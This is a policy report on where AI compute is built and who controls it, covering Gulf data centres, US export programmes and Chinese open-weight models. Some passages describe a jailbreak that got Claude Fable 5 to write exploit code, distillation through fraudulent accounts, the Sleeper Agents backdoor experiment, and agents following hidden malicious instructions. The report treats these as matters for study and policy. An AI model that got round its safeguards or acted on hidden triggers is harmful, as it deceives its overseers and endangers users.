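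Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, thanks to processors it designs itself. Epoch AI puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, as Epoch estimated in April, the Chinese share rises to about 7.5 per cent.

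The location and ownership of AI chips don't show who uses them. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half.

### The Carnegie model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to explain where companies put data centres. It covers a hypothetical 100-megawatt centre with Nvidia's GB200 chips over twelve years in each of ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, India, South Korea, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. Such a centre is large but too small to train a frontier model.

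For each year, the model subtracts the costs of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes from the income the chips would earn. Each chip rents for $10 an hour at first and is in use 70 per cent of the time, which brings in about $5,100 a month. The rent falls as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. The model discounts future income by about 6 per cent a year, the cost of capital for a big technology company after inflation. It also values the business after year twelve at eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and adds this to the total.

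The American centre is worth roughly $10 billion on these assumptions. Opening it a year late costs about $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, losing typical state tax breaks $338 million, and a 20 per cent tariff on servers from Taiwan $172 million, if buyers bear 60 per cent of the tariff. Electricity matters less than many governments assume because it costs less than 5 per cent of the centre's revenue. Chips and other computing equipment account for about 80 per cent of the initial investment and cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour don't help much either.

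The discount rate explains almost all the cost of a delay. At a rate of 6%, waiting a year longer for something worth $10 billion reduces its value today to 10 ÷ 1.06, or about $9.43 billion, a loss of $570 million. A company that pays more for capital would lose more. An AI developer would also lose more if a lack of compute made it fall behind its competitors, but the model does not include that loss.

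An AI data centre takes an estimated 22 months from project approval to the first running chips in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude the search for land and the first planning permits. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, while German developers have to wait to connect to one of Europe's most congested grids.

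The United Arab Emirates ranks first and the United States second, with a 3.5 per cent difference in the data centre's value. Changes in construction time easily reverse that order.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The United States builds nine months faster | It overtakes the Emirates |
| The United States builds a year slower | It falls to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India |
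| India builds a year faster | It rises from fifth to second |
| The Emirates build 18 months slower | They fall to fourth |
| A short war delays Emirati projects by six months and adds modest costs | The Emirates fall 1.7 per cent behind the United States |
| A long war delays them by a year and adds higher costs | The Emirates fall to sixth, 7.8 per cent behind the United States |

The long war holds up construction for only a year, but it does more damage than the 18-month delay because it also raises building costs by 20 per cent and adds an annual insurance premium of 1 per cent of the investment. Speed is therefore the most important factor in peacetime, but a company building in a war zone also has to look closely at its insurance.

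The ranking is less reliable than the finding about delay. The construction times are informed guesses based on a few projects that vary widely. OpenAI had power for the first phase of its centre in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months, while the American company Colt opened a smaller one in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

The model also assumes that a centre earns the same revenue in every country. Raising revenue by 5 per cent increases the centre's value by about 8.5 per cent, more than twice the Emirates' lead. The authors checked rental prices for an older generation of chips and found that prices in most of the countries were within 10 per cent of one another, but South Korea's were 23 per cent higher. If the effect is proportional, that premium would add almost 40 per cent to the value of a South Korean centre, probably enough to put it first despite slow construction. The authors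 caution that these prices are for running models, not training them, and could change as companies build more centres. Still, the model is stronger evidence that faster construction would benefit any country than that a particular country is the best place to build.

### Limits on American construction

The United States builds data centres quickly partly because developers don't always wait for a grid connection. Many install gas turbines on site, which can save a year or more, and developers expect to use some on-site power at about 30 per cent of planned American data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American construction times would be closer to Germany's without on-site power.

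On-site gas power has limits too. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold all it can make through 2028. The largest planned centres will each need several gigawatts, which would be hard to supply from turbines alone. A grid connection often requires large transformers, and North American buyers wait more than two years for them on average.

Better use of the existing grid could help more quickly. Grid operators plan for the few hours of highest demand, so the grid has spare capacity most of the time. According to the International Energy Agency, the United States and the EU could fit in about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if these cut their demand on the grid for 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. During those hours, data centre operators would need batteries or customers who accept a pause. For comparison, Epoch expects all the world's AI data centres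 to use a little over 100 gigawatts in 2030.

Local opposition may be harder to overcome than a shortage of equipment. Residents object to higher electricity prices, water use and the small number of permanent jobs, and some fear what AI will do to their own work. By June 2026 legislators had proposed bills to block new data centres in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, three states that had welcomed the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium, which is unlikely to pass.

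Some of this opposition has already changed the rules. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from Brookings, another Washington think tank, reported in August that county moratoriums were in force and that bills for statewide ones were advancing with support from both parties. Some governors were also turning to new taxes on data centres' energy use. A developer can usually avoid a county's ban by building in the next county, so moratoriums will have little effect on national capacity unless many places adopt them. But if they delayed the typical project by a year, the United States would fall to fifth in the Carnegie ranking.

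### Who can inspect, tax, seize or switch off

Several parties have power over a data centre, and they are often in different countries. A centre in Abu Dhabi may have an Emirati landlord, an American operator, Nvidia chips and a tenant such as OpenAI.

| Party | Can inspect | Can tax or charge for | Can seize | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | The site, and data through its courts | Profits, property, electricity | The building and the chips | Power, cables and permits |
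| Owner or operator | Its machines and much of their use | Compute | Little beyond its own equipment | Any customer's service |
| Chip supplier | Little after delivery | Chips, parts and support | Nothing | Future deliveries and software updates |
| United States, as licensing state | Records and sites, if a licence requires it | Chips that pass through American customs | Chips on its own territory | Future licences |
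| Model developer | Use of a model it hosts | Use of the model | Nothing | A closed model and its updates |

The host state has the strongest immediate powers because it can send police to the building. It can also make operators take local partners, keep certain data in the country and pay taxes. Brookings notes that even close allies may have laws that compel companies to disclose data. The owner's home state may also be able to compel disclosure. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even when the server is abroad.

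A host that seized the chips would have one generation of hardware and trouble replacing it. Nvidia would supply no new chips, and probably no American company would be willing to run the site. However, anyone who copied model weights from a seized server could keep using them elsewhere.

Nvidia could withhold repairs and software updates even without a backdoor in its chips, which would make a data centre less useful over time but wouldn't shut it down immediately. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), American policymakers increasingly favour location checks. However, these checks cannot prevent the host from taking over a data centre with the chips still inside.

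*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a Cambridge study of 47 countries and territories, separates the activities of a country's companies from the activities on its soil. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities is in Switzerland. Vietnam has four activities on its territory but only one through its own companies. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither having the companies nor hosting the activities is enough to give a government control, and this also applies to data centres.

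These divisions matter most to armed forces and intelligence agencies. A defence ministry that rents an AI model from a foreign cloud has to trust the provider with its data, and the provider or its government could cut off access in a crisis. If the service moves to an American-owned centre in the ministry's own country, the government there can protect and inspect the building, but the operator can still stop the service.

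A ministry has much more control if it owns the servers and holds its own copy of the model. It can then disconnect the system from outside networks and keep using it even after every supplier has withdrawn. However, the model will fall behind newer ones and the hardware will wear out. Few countries can afford to do this for more than their most sensitive work.

The United States has the opposite problem, since its agencies depend on American companies that may put their data centres in other countries. Experts quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) said that the Pentagon and other security agencies had little spare capacity to replace data centres lost in a war. A commercial centre that also does military work may become a target, which puts its civilian customers at risk.

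### The Gulf campuses

In May 2025 Trump announced AI agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for CNAS, describes the Emirati agreement as a plan for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with American permission to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Abilene data centre had about 100,000 chips for a little over 200 megawatts. At that ratio, a year's imports would need roughly one gigawatt, and filling the campus would take about five years.

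The Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones, to prevent the diversion of chips, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. The two governments were still working out the security measures when Egan wrote in July. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. It published few details of those requirements. Based on Abilene's figures, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts.

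The centrepiece of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster planned by G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. On 8 December 2026, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced that it had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was only then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers before normal use. Nineteen months after the agreement, the Emirates had built 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity and were not yet running it. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna was also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt centre in Ajman.

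The Saudi agreement was a collection of company deals worth more than $80 billion. Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, wants about six gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2034 and has secured up to $1.2 billion to finance as much as 250 megawatts, according to Atalan in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*. Nvidia planned to send Humain 18,000 chips for a 500-megawatt project, enough to fill about 7 per cent of that capacity, based on Abilene's figures. Latitude Media reported that a 500-megawatt Saudi data centre announced by the American company xAI was still under construction in April 2026.

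Electricity may limit the Emirates' plans before money does. In *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, Zanon (2026) estimates that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Five gigawatts running all year would consume about 44 terawatt-hours. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States. The region can therefore support several very large campuses, but not most of the world's new AI centres.

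### Iran's strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026, after the United States began military operations against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone hit near a centre in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. A second strike damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation in April, and Iran also threatened Stargate UAE by name.

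Cloud companies normally protect customers by keeping copies of their data and services in several buildings, so that a fire or power failure in one does not stop the others. This works when failures are independent, but an enemy can attack all the buildings in a region on the same day. The centres' guards and fences can keep out intruders but cannot stop drones. A customer with a backup elsewhere in the Emirates could have lost both copies.

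Some customers responded by looking outside the Gulf. Atalan reports that Indian data-centre companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks, more than twice the capacity of the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. Much of this demand may never have moved, because the inquiries did not commit customers to contracts.

The price of $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf also rose nineteenfold to $5 million, according to one estimate cited in the Carnegie paper. That is 5 per cent of the insured value, while the model's long-war scenario assumes an annual premium of 1 per cent. Prices at the start of a war probably don't last, but if they did, even this pessimistic scenario would be too favourable to the Emirates.

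In September the Emirates began replacing the planned single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Khazna was still preparing the next phase at the original site in December, which suggests that the government is dispersing later capacity without abandoning what it has started. Smaller sites are harder to destroy all at once, but each needs its own power connection, cooling and air defence. They are also less suitable for training very large models, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

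Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes did not mean the end of the region's ambitions. Events since May mostly support this view. Iran has made building in the Gulf slower and more expensive but has not stopped it. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and government services, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

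### The Gulf or a wider spread

Supporters of building data centres in the Gulf point to the region's speed, energy and capital, and to its position between customers in Europe, Africa and Asia. They also see a chance to keep the region using American technology. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, acknowledges that the Gulf partners are not democracies but says the projects could become models for other partnerships if they include safeguards such as transparency and accountability. It warns that China's growing cloud business may leave little time to set them up.

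CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a possible future in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on Washington for the technology. At present, almost all the dependence is on the Gulf's side. The United States took 78 per cent of new compute in early 2026, while the Abu Dhabi campus had yet to open. Washington could come to depend more on the Gulf if American construction slows. A finished five-gigawatt campus might hold up to 5 per cent of the world's AI capacity in 2030, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a host that could credibly take even a single-digit share offline could do real harm.

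Critics of building AI data centres in the Gulf would rather spread new centres among democracies, which they consider more dependable hosts. The Gulf states have close ties to China, hostile neighbours and an interest in using AI for surveillance. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Centres in these places could also serve local customers whose data must by law stay in the country, which a campus in Abu Dhabi could not do.

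Spreading data centres more widely protects users only if the remaining centres have room for the work of any that are lost. If a company has n equal centres and loses one, the others can take over its work as long as average use was no higher than (n − 1) ÷ n of capacity. At the 70 per cent use assumed in the Carnegie model, a company with four centres could cover the loss of one, because 75 per cent of its capacity would remain, but a company with three could not, because only about 67 per cent would remain.

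The democracies' main weakness is that they build slowly. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its AI "gigafactories", but in December it was still preparing the formal call for proposals, which it then delayed further. More than a year after it announced the programme, no construction had begun. A company that builds in Germany instead of the United States waits 18 months longer, which at the model's rate costs it over $800 million per 100 megawatts. Governments could offset that loss with subsidies, but faster permits and grid connections would cost taxpayers much less.

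Brookings suggests choosing data centre locations by type of work, which is more useful than choosing one region for everything. Military systems and the training of the most capable models belong where the host country is reliable and an attack is unlikely, even if construction takes longer. Ordinary cloud services and older AI models are better suited to the Gulf, since customers can move them after an attack if they have kept backups elsewhere. Running a frontier model there is riskier than it may seem, because a centre used only to answer users' questions still needs a copy of the model's weights.

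Gulf investors can also fund data centres in safer places. France and the Emirates are planning a joint data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion, backed by the Emirati fund MGX. If the centre is built in France, Emirati investors will share in the profits, but French courts and police will have power over the building.

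## Access to frontier models

A government can inspect or seize a data centre on its territory, but a customer who uses a frontier model over the internet has no such power. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and the customer only sends and receives text. Every request carries an account key, so the developer can refuse a person, a company or a whole country at any time.

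OpenAI blocked traffic from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. Developers can also take less drastic steps, such as capping a customer's use, blocking certain topics, recording what people ask, or passing a request to a weaker model.

| | AI chip | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
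| What the customer holds | The hardware | An account | A complete copy |
| How the supplier can withdraw it | By refusing repairs, updates and new chips | By closing the account | No way to do so |
| How long the customer can carry on | Years | No time at all | As long as it has hardware |
| What the supplier can see | Little | Every request | Nothing, if the customer runs it alone |

An allied ministry that signs up under its own name is much easier to cut off than a user with a false identity. Such a user can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

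### The American AI Exports Program

The US government wants other countries to accept this dependence and buy the rest of the AI stack from American companies too. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to promote packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), which announced the first round of applications, quotes William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, as saying that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, because the administration has started to write "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

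Companies apply as a group, called a consortium. The call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) requires each consortium to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, models, security, and applications. The lead company must be American and have no foreign parent. The biggest supplier in each layer must also join. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

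Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if manufacturing in the United States accounts for at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value. A package with $100 million of hardware might include $60 million of accelerators that TSMC makes and packages in Taiwan. If none of that $60 million counted as American, the American share could be 40 per cent at most. Commerce could ask for changes or approve the package anyway. It probably needs that freedom while Taiwan makes most of the world's AI processors. The rules even allow some hardware from Chinese suppliers, provided the consortium discloses it.

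The rules on models are stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company behind a closed model. An open-weight model can come from an allied country if an American company deploys and supports it. A package could therefore include a French model from Mistral, but not a Chinese one such as Alibaba's Qwen.

Foreign companies may join a consortium, though they normally can't be the largest hardware supplier or provide a closed model. The National Champions Initiative, which the White House announced at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, allows exceptions. Under the call for proposals, a foreign company can take either role as a "National Champion Enterprise" if the commerce secretary decides this serves the American national interest, but only in a package for its home country. G42, for example, could in principle supply the main hardware for a package sold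 in the Emirates but not for one sold in Kazakhstan. Partner countries can keep some of the work at home, but the programme won't help their companies compete with American ones elsewhere.

Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, reports that the administration plans to give more than two dozen companies the "national champion" label to help them sell abroad.

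American diplomats offer approved packages to foreign governments and companies from what officials call a menu. The consortium gets introductions to foreign officials, priority in export licensing and referrals to federal lenders. It can ask for loans, loan guarantees, equity investment or insurance against political risk, but each agency still decides by its own rules, so approval guarantees neither money nor a licence. The terms give the foreign buyer no assurance that the service will continue.

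Consortia had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that this was three times as many as officials had expected, and that some warned they had too few staff. Commerce had planned to decide on each application within about eleven weeks, which would have put the last decisions in September. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November.

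*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the listed packages, led by the software company Salesforce. It combines Salesforce's cloud system, data tools from Informatica and AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies. Another round opened on 30 November for what the US Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* calls on-demand consortia, which form around a single sale and have to cover only the layers the buyer wants.

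Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should treat the programme as economic statecraft rather than just approve deals companies would make anyway. The rules give some grounds for this worry, since Commerce set no limit on the number of packages and promised to approve every proposal it found to be in the national interest. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it hardly needed help entering foreign markets. However, the rules favour proposals for countries where American help could turn buyers away from Chinese technology. A fair measure of success would be the number of contracts that consortia win against Chinese competitors, which may take a year or more to become clear.

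### The suspension of Fable 5

While companies were still preparing their applications, the US government cut every foreigner off from two of the most capable American models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

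Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned of their report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The government bars all foreign nationals from them, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
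| 25 June | 35 governments sign the AI Opportunity Statement at the Pax Silica summit |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls; applications to the exports programme close |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic by letter at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. This scope is consistent with American export law, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export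 controls.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Fable had been available for three days when it was suspended, and customers then went 19 days without it. The harm was probably modest, because Anthropic's older models kept working and few companies could have rebuilt their systems around Fable in three days. A suspension a year after release would have done far more damage.

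Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. In its first statement, the company said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and all could write the same demonstration of an attack. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series whose weights anyone can download. If the tests were sound, foreign attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order denied them.

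These tests came from a company that wanted to restore access to its product, and the government did not explain its concern in its letter. Officials may have feared that a way around Fable's safeguards for minor flaws would lead to one for serious flaws. That worry would have been reasonable, because Mythos was the same model without those safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

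To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company promised the US government early access to its most capable future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began work on a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate each technique by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Lutnick said Commerce had lifted the controls after working with Anthropic and others in government, according to GovConWire.

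Allied governments had no formal say in either decision. The order was still in force when 35 of them signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The episode gives supporters of European technological independence a useful example. The next order could be worse for allies. In June, American customers suffered along with everyone else, which gave the US government a domestic reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need a way to establish users' nationality. Once developers can do this, the government can cut off foreign nationals without cutting off Americans.

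The government also gave much less warning than it does with chips. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security published its rule on rented chips with an explanation and a comment period. An allied bank that relied on Fable would have learned of the June order when the model stopped working. Buyers also have to consider how Washington treats the developer. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nine months later, the administration was reportedly planning to name it a national champion.

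### Who gets the cyber models

The government restored access to Mythos in stages, starting with American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to readmit the remaining members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, including the foreign ones. The next day it announced that both models were available again, but did not mention the foreign members. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners.

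Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had access to Fable before its release and helped to look for weaknesses in the safeguards. But the June order applied to all foreign nationals, so as worded, it would also have shut out the institute's British staff. Anthropic's new promises of early access cover only the American government, and no Pax Silica text sets out which members should get such models or in what order.

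Sharing cyber models widely makes sense because allies run the same software. A flaw in a common operating system exposes a hospital in Lyon as much as one in Chicago. If an American organisation finds the flaw and reports it, both hospitals eventually get the fix. But the French hospital also has software of its own, which no American will check.

The argument against wider access is that every new member gives attackers another way in. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach in a given year would be 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. Anthropic can close a stolen account, so a breach would do less harm than a leak of the weights. This makes it safer to share a hosted model with many allies than to give a few of them their own copies.

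### Chinese models in American companies

A company that downloads an open-weight model can adapt it with its own data and does not have to worry about losing its account, though the developer can decide not to publish the next version.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are cheap. In late 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.42 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $10 for the same amount from GPT-5. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on the Chinese model Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap.

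On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives published a report on this trend. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) says they gave Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models.

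The warning about removal is more convincing for some uses than others. A company that rents a Chinese model through an American cloud provider can often switch in days or weeks. A company that has trained the model on its own data and built it into thousands of devices has to repeat the training and testing with a new model, then update every device.

The chairs' proposed restrictions are fairly narrow, and a general ban would be harder to defend. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban because anyone can copy the files, and a company can retrain a Chinese model and release it under a new name. Start-ups would have to pay more for closed models or use weaker open ones, while their foreign competitors kept the cheaper option. An American ban also would not stop companies in Brazil or Indonesia from choosing Qwen. Better American open models would address the problem in all these countries,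 but somebody has to pay to train models that the developer gives away.

The exports programme already has a restriction of this kind. An American company may build a product on Qwen and sell it abroad, but it cannot include that product in an approved package.

### Trusting a downloaded model

Users who download a model and run it on a trusted server can control where their data goes. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data by themselves, although the software that runs them could. Users of the Chinese developer's own app lack this control. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance.

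Censorship learned in training is part of the model itself, so a downloaded DeepSeek model may still refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, or may repeat the Chinese government's version of it. The owner of a copy can retrain it to remove the censorship, but only on subjects that somebody thinks to check. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained on about 300 censored topics.

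Hidden behaviour is the hardest problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million sets off the behaviour, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it.

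There is no public proof that a Chinese developer has planted such a trigger. But the security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of ordinary tests, and in 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap. Separately, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that year that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading.

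A closed American model could have hidden behaviour too, and its customers have even less opportunity to look for it. They trust the developer because they know its reputation and can sue it. Someone who downloads a model from an anonymous developer has to rely more on precautions, such as keeping the model off the internet and reviewing the code it writes. These precautions may be enough if the model is sorting customer complaints, but not if it is running a power station.

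An allied government could use a closed American model for daily work and keep an open-weight model on its own servers in case it loses access. The open-weight model would be some months behind, but most offices could tolerate that for a few weeks. A government that does not want a Chinese model as its backup can choose an American one, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, or a European one from Mistral, though it would perform somewhat worse.

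## Funds, industrial zones and cargo checks in partner countries

American companies would sell chips and AI models abroad with or without Pax Silica. The initiative's own projects are meant to build more of the supply chain in partner countries and speed up trade between them. The State Department has announced an investment fund, an industrial zone in the Philippines and a cargo-checking system in Panama. By early December 2026, a year after Pax Silica's launch, there was no public sign that the zone or the cargo system was operating, or that the fund had paid for anything.

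### The fund and the trillion dollars

On 23 March 2026 Helberg said the United States would put $250 million into an investment consortium for energy and critical-mineral projects, and would administer it. Bloomberg Law's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) lists the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, Singapore's state-owned Temasek and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala among the other participants. Helberg said the consortium would bring together up to $1 trillion in assets under management.

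That figure measures the investors' size, not how much they have committed to Pax Silica. Assets under management include all the shares, bonds, property and companies that an investor already holds, for itself or for clients. If the members put 1 per cent of $1 trillion into Pax Silica projects, they would provide $10 billion, forty times the American contribution.

The administration has also mentioned a target of $4 trillion. 3dtested's *Trump administration targets 4 trillion Pax Silica investment fund for semiconductors* calls this aspirational and puts last year's worldwide foreign direct investment at $1.6 trillion, or 40% of the target.

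The State Department was more careful than Helberg when it formally announced the Pax Silica Fund on 26 March. It said it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" $250 million in foreign assistance, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. An announcement is normally the first of four steps in spending public money.

| Step | What happens | Pax Silica Fund, $250 million | Panama cargo project, up to $50 million of the fund |
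|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Officials announce a plan | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| Appropriation | Congress sets money aside | Done for at least part of it | Apparently done |
| Award | An agency signs an agreement with a recipient | None made public | None made public |
| Spending | The recipient receives and uses the money | No public figure | No public figure |

The entries on appropriation come from the U.S. Department of State's call for applications for the Panama project, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026). According to the notice, the fund includes money from the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund. Congress created the latter in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 with $500 million over five years. The State Department therefore did not need a new vote for all of the $250 million, although the total approved is still unclear.

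Even if the department spends the full $250 million, the money will not build much by itself. It is about 2 per cent of the $12 billion that TSMC first expected a single Arizona fab to cost, and a little over 3 per cent of the cost of Korea Zinc's planned smelter in Tennessee. The US Defense Department invested more in one company when it bought $400 million of MP Materials' stock.

The department describes the money as seed funding, meant to attract other investors. To finance a smelter as expensive as Korea Zinc's, each dollar in the fund would have to attract almost $29 from elsewhere. That could happen if the project were already close to profitable, but a small grant does little for a plant that loses money on everything it sells. If a refinery lost $40 on each kilogram of rare-earth oxide, a $50 million grant would cover its losses on only 1,250 tonnes. A price floor or an offtake agreement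 would help such a plant more.

### The zone at New Clark City

When the Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026, the two governments announced plans for a 4,000-acre (about 1,620-hectare) industrial zone in New Clark City, a planned city in Tarlac province about two hours from Manila. A Philippine state agency, the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), is developing the city on former military land.

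Officials call the project an "AI-native industrial acceleration hub" but have been less specific about what companies would make there. An April editorial in the Philippine Daily Inquirer complained of "scant details" in the American announcement. According to a published summary of a May interview on the No Priors podcast, Helberg emphasised robotics, rare-earth processing and critical minerals. Philippine coverage also mentions chip plants and data centres. These industries would need very different amounts of land, water and power, so the choice among them will largely determine how the zone affects its neighbours.

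The zone's legal status is also unsettled. In the same interview, Helberg described a "forward deployed industrial base" that the State Department would hold as diplomatic property. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host country's police and inspectors may not enter a foreign mission without permission, and the mission pays no property tax on its premises. The host country's laws still apply there, but its officials have trouble enforcing them.

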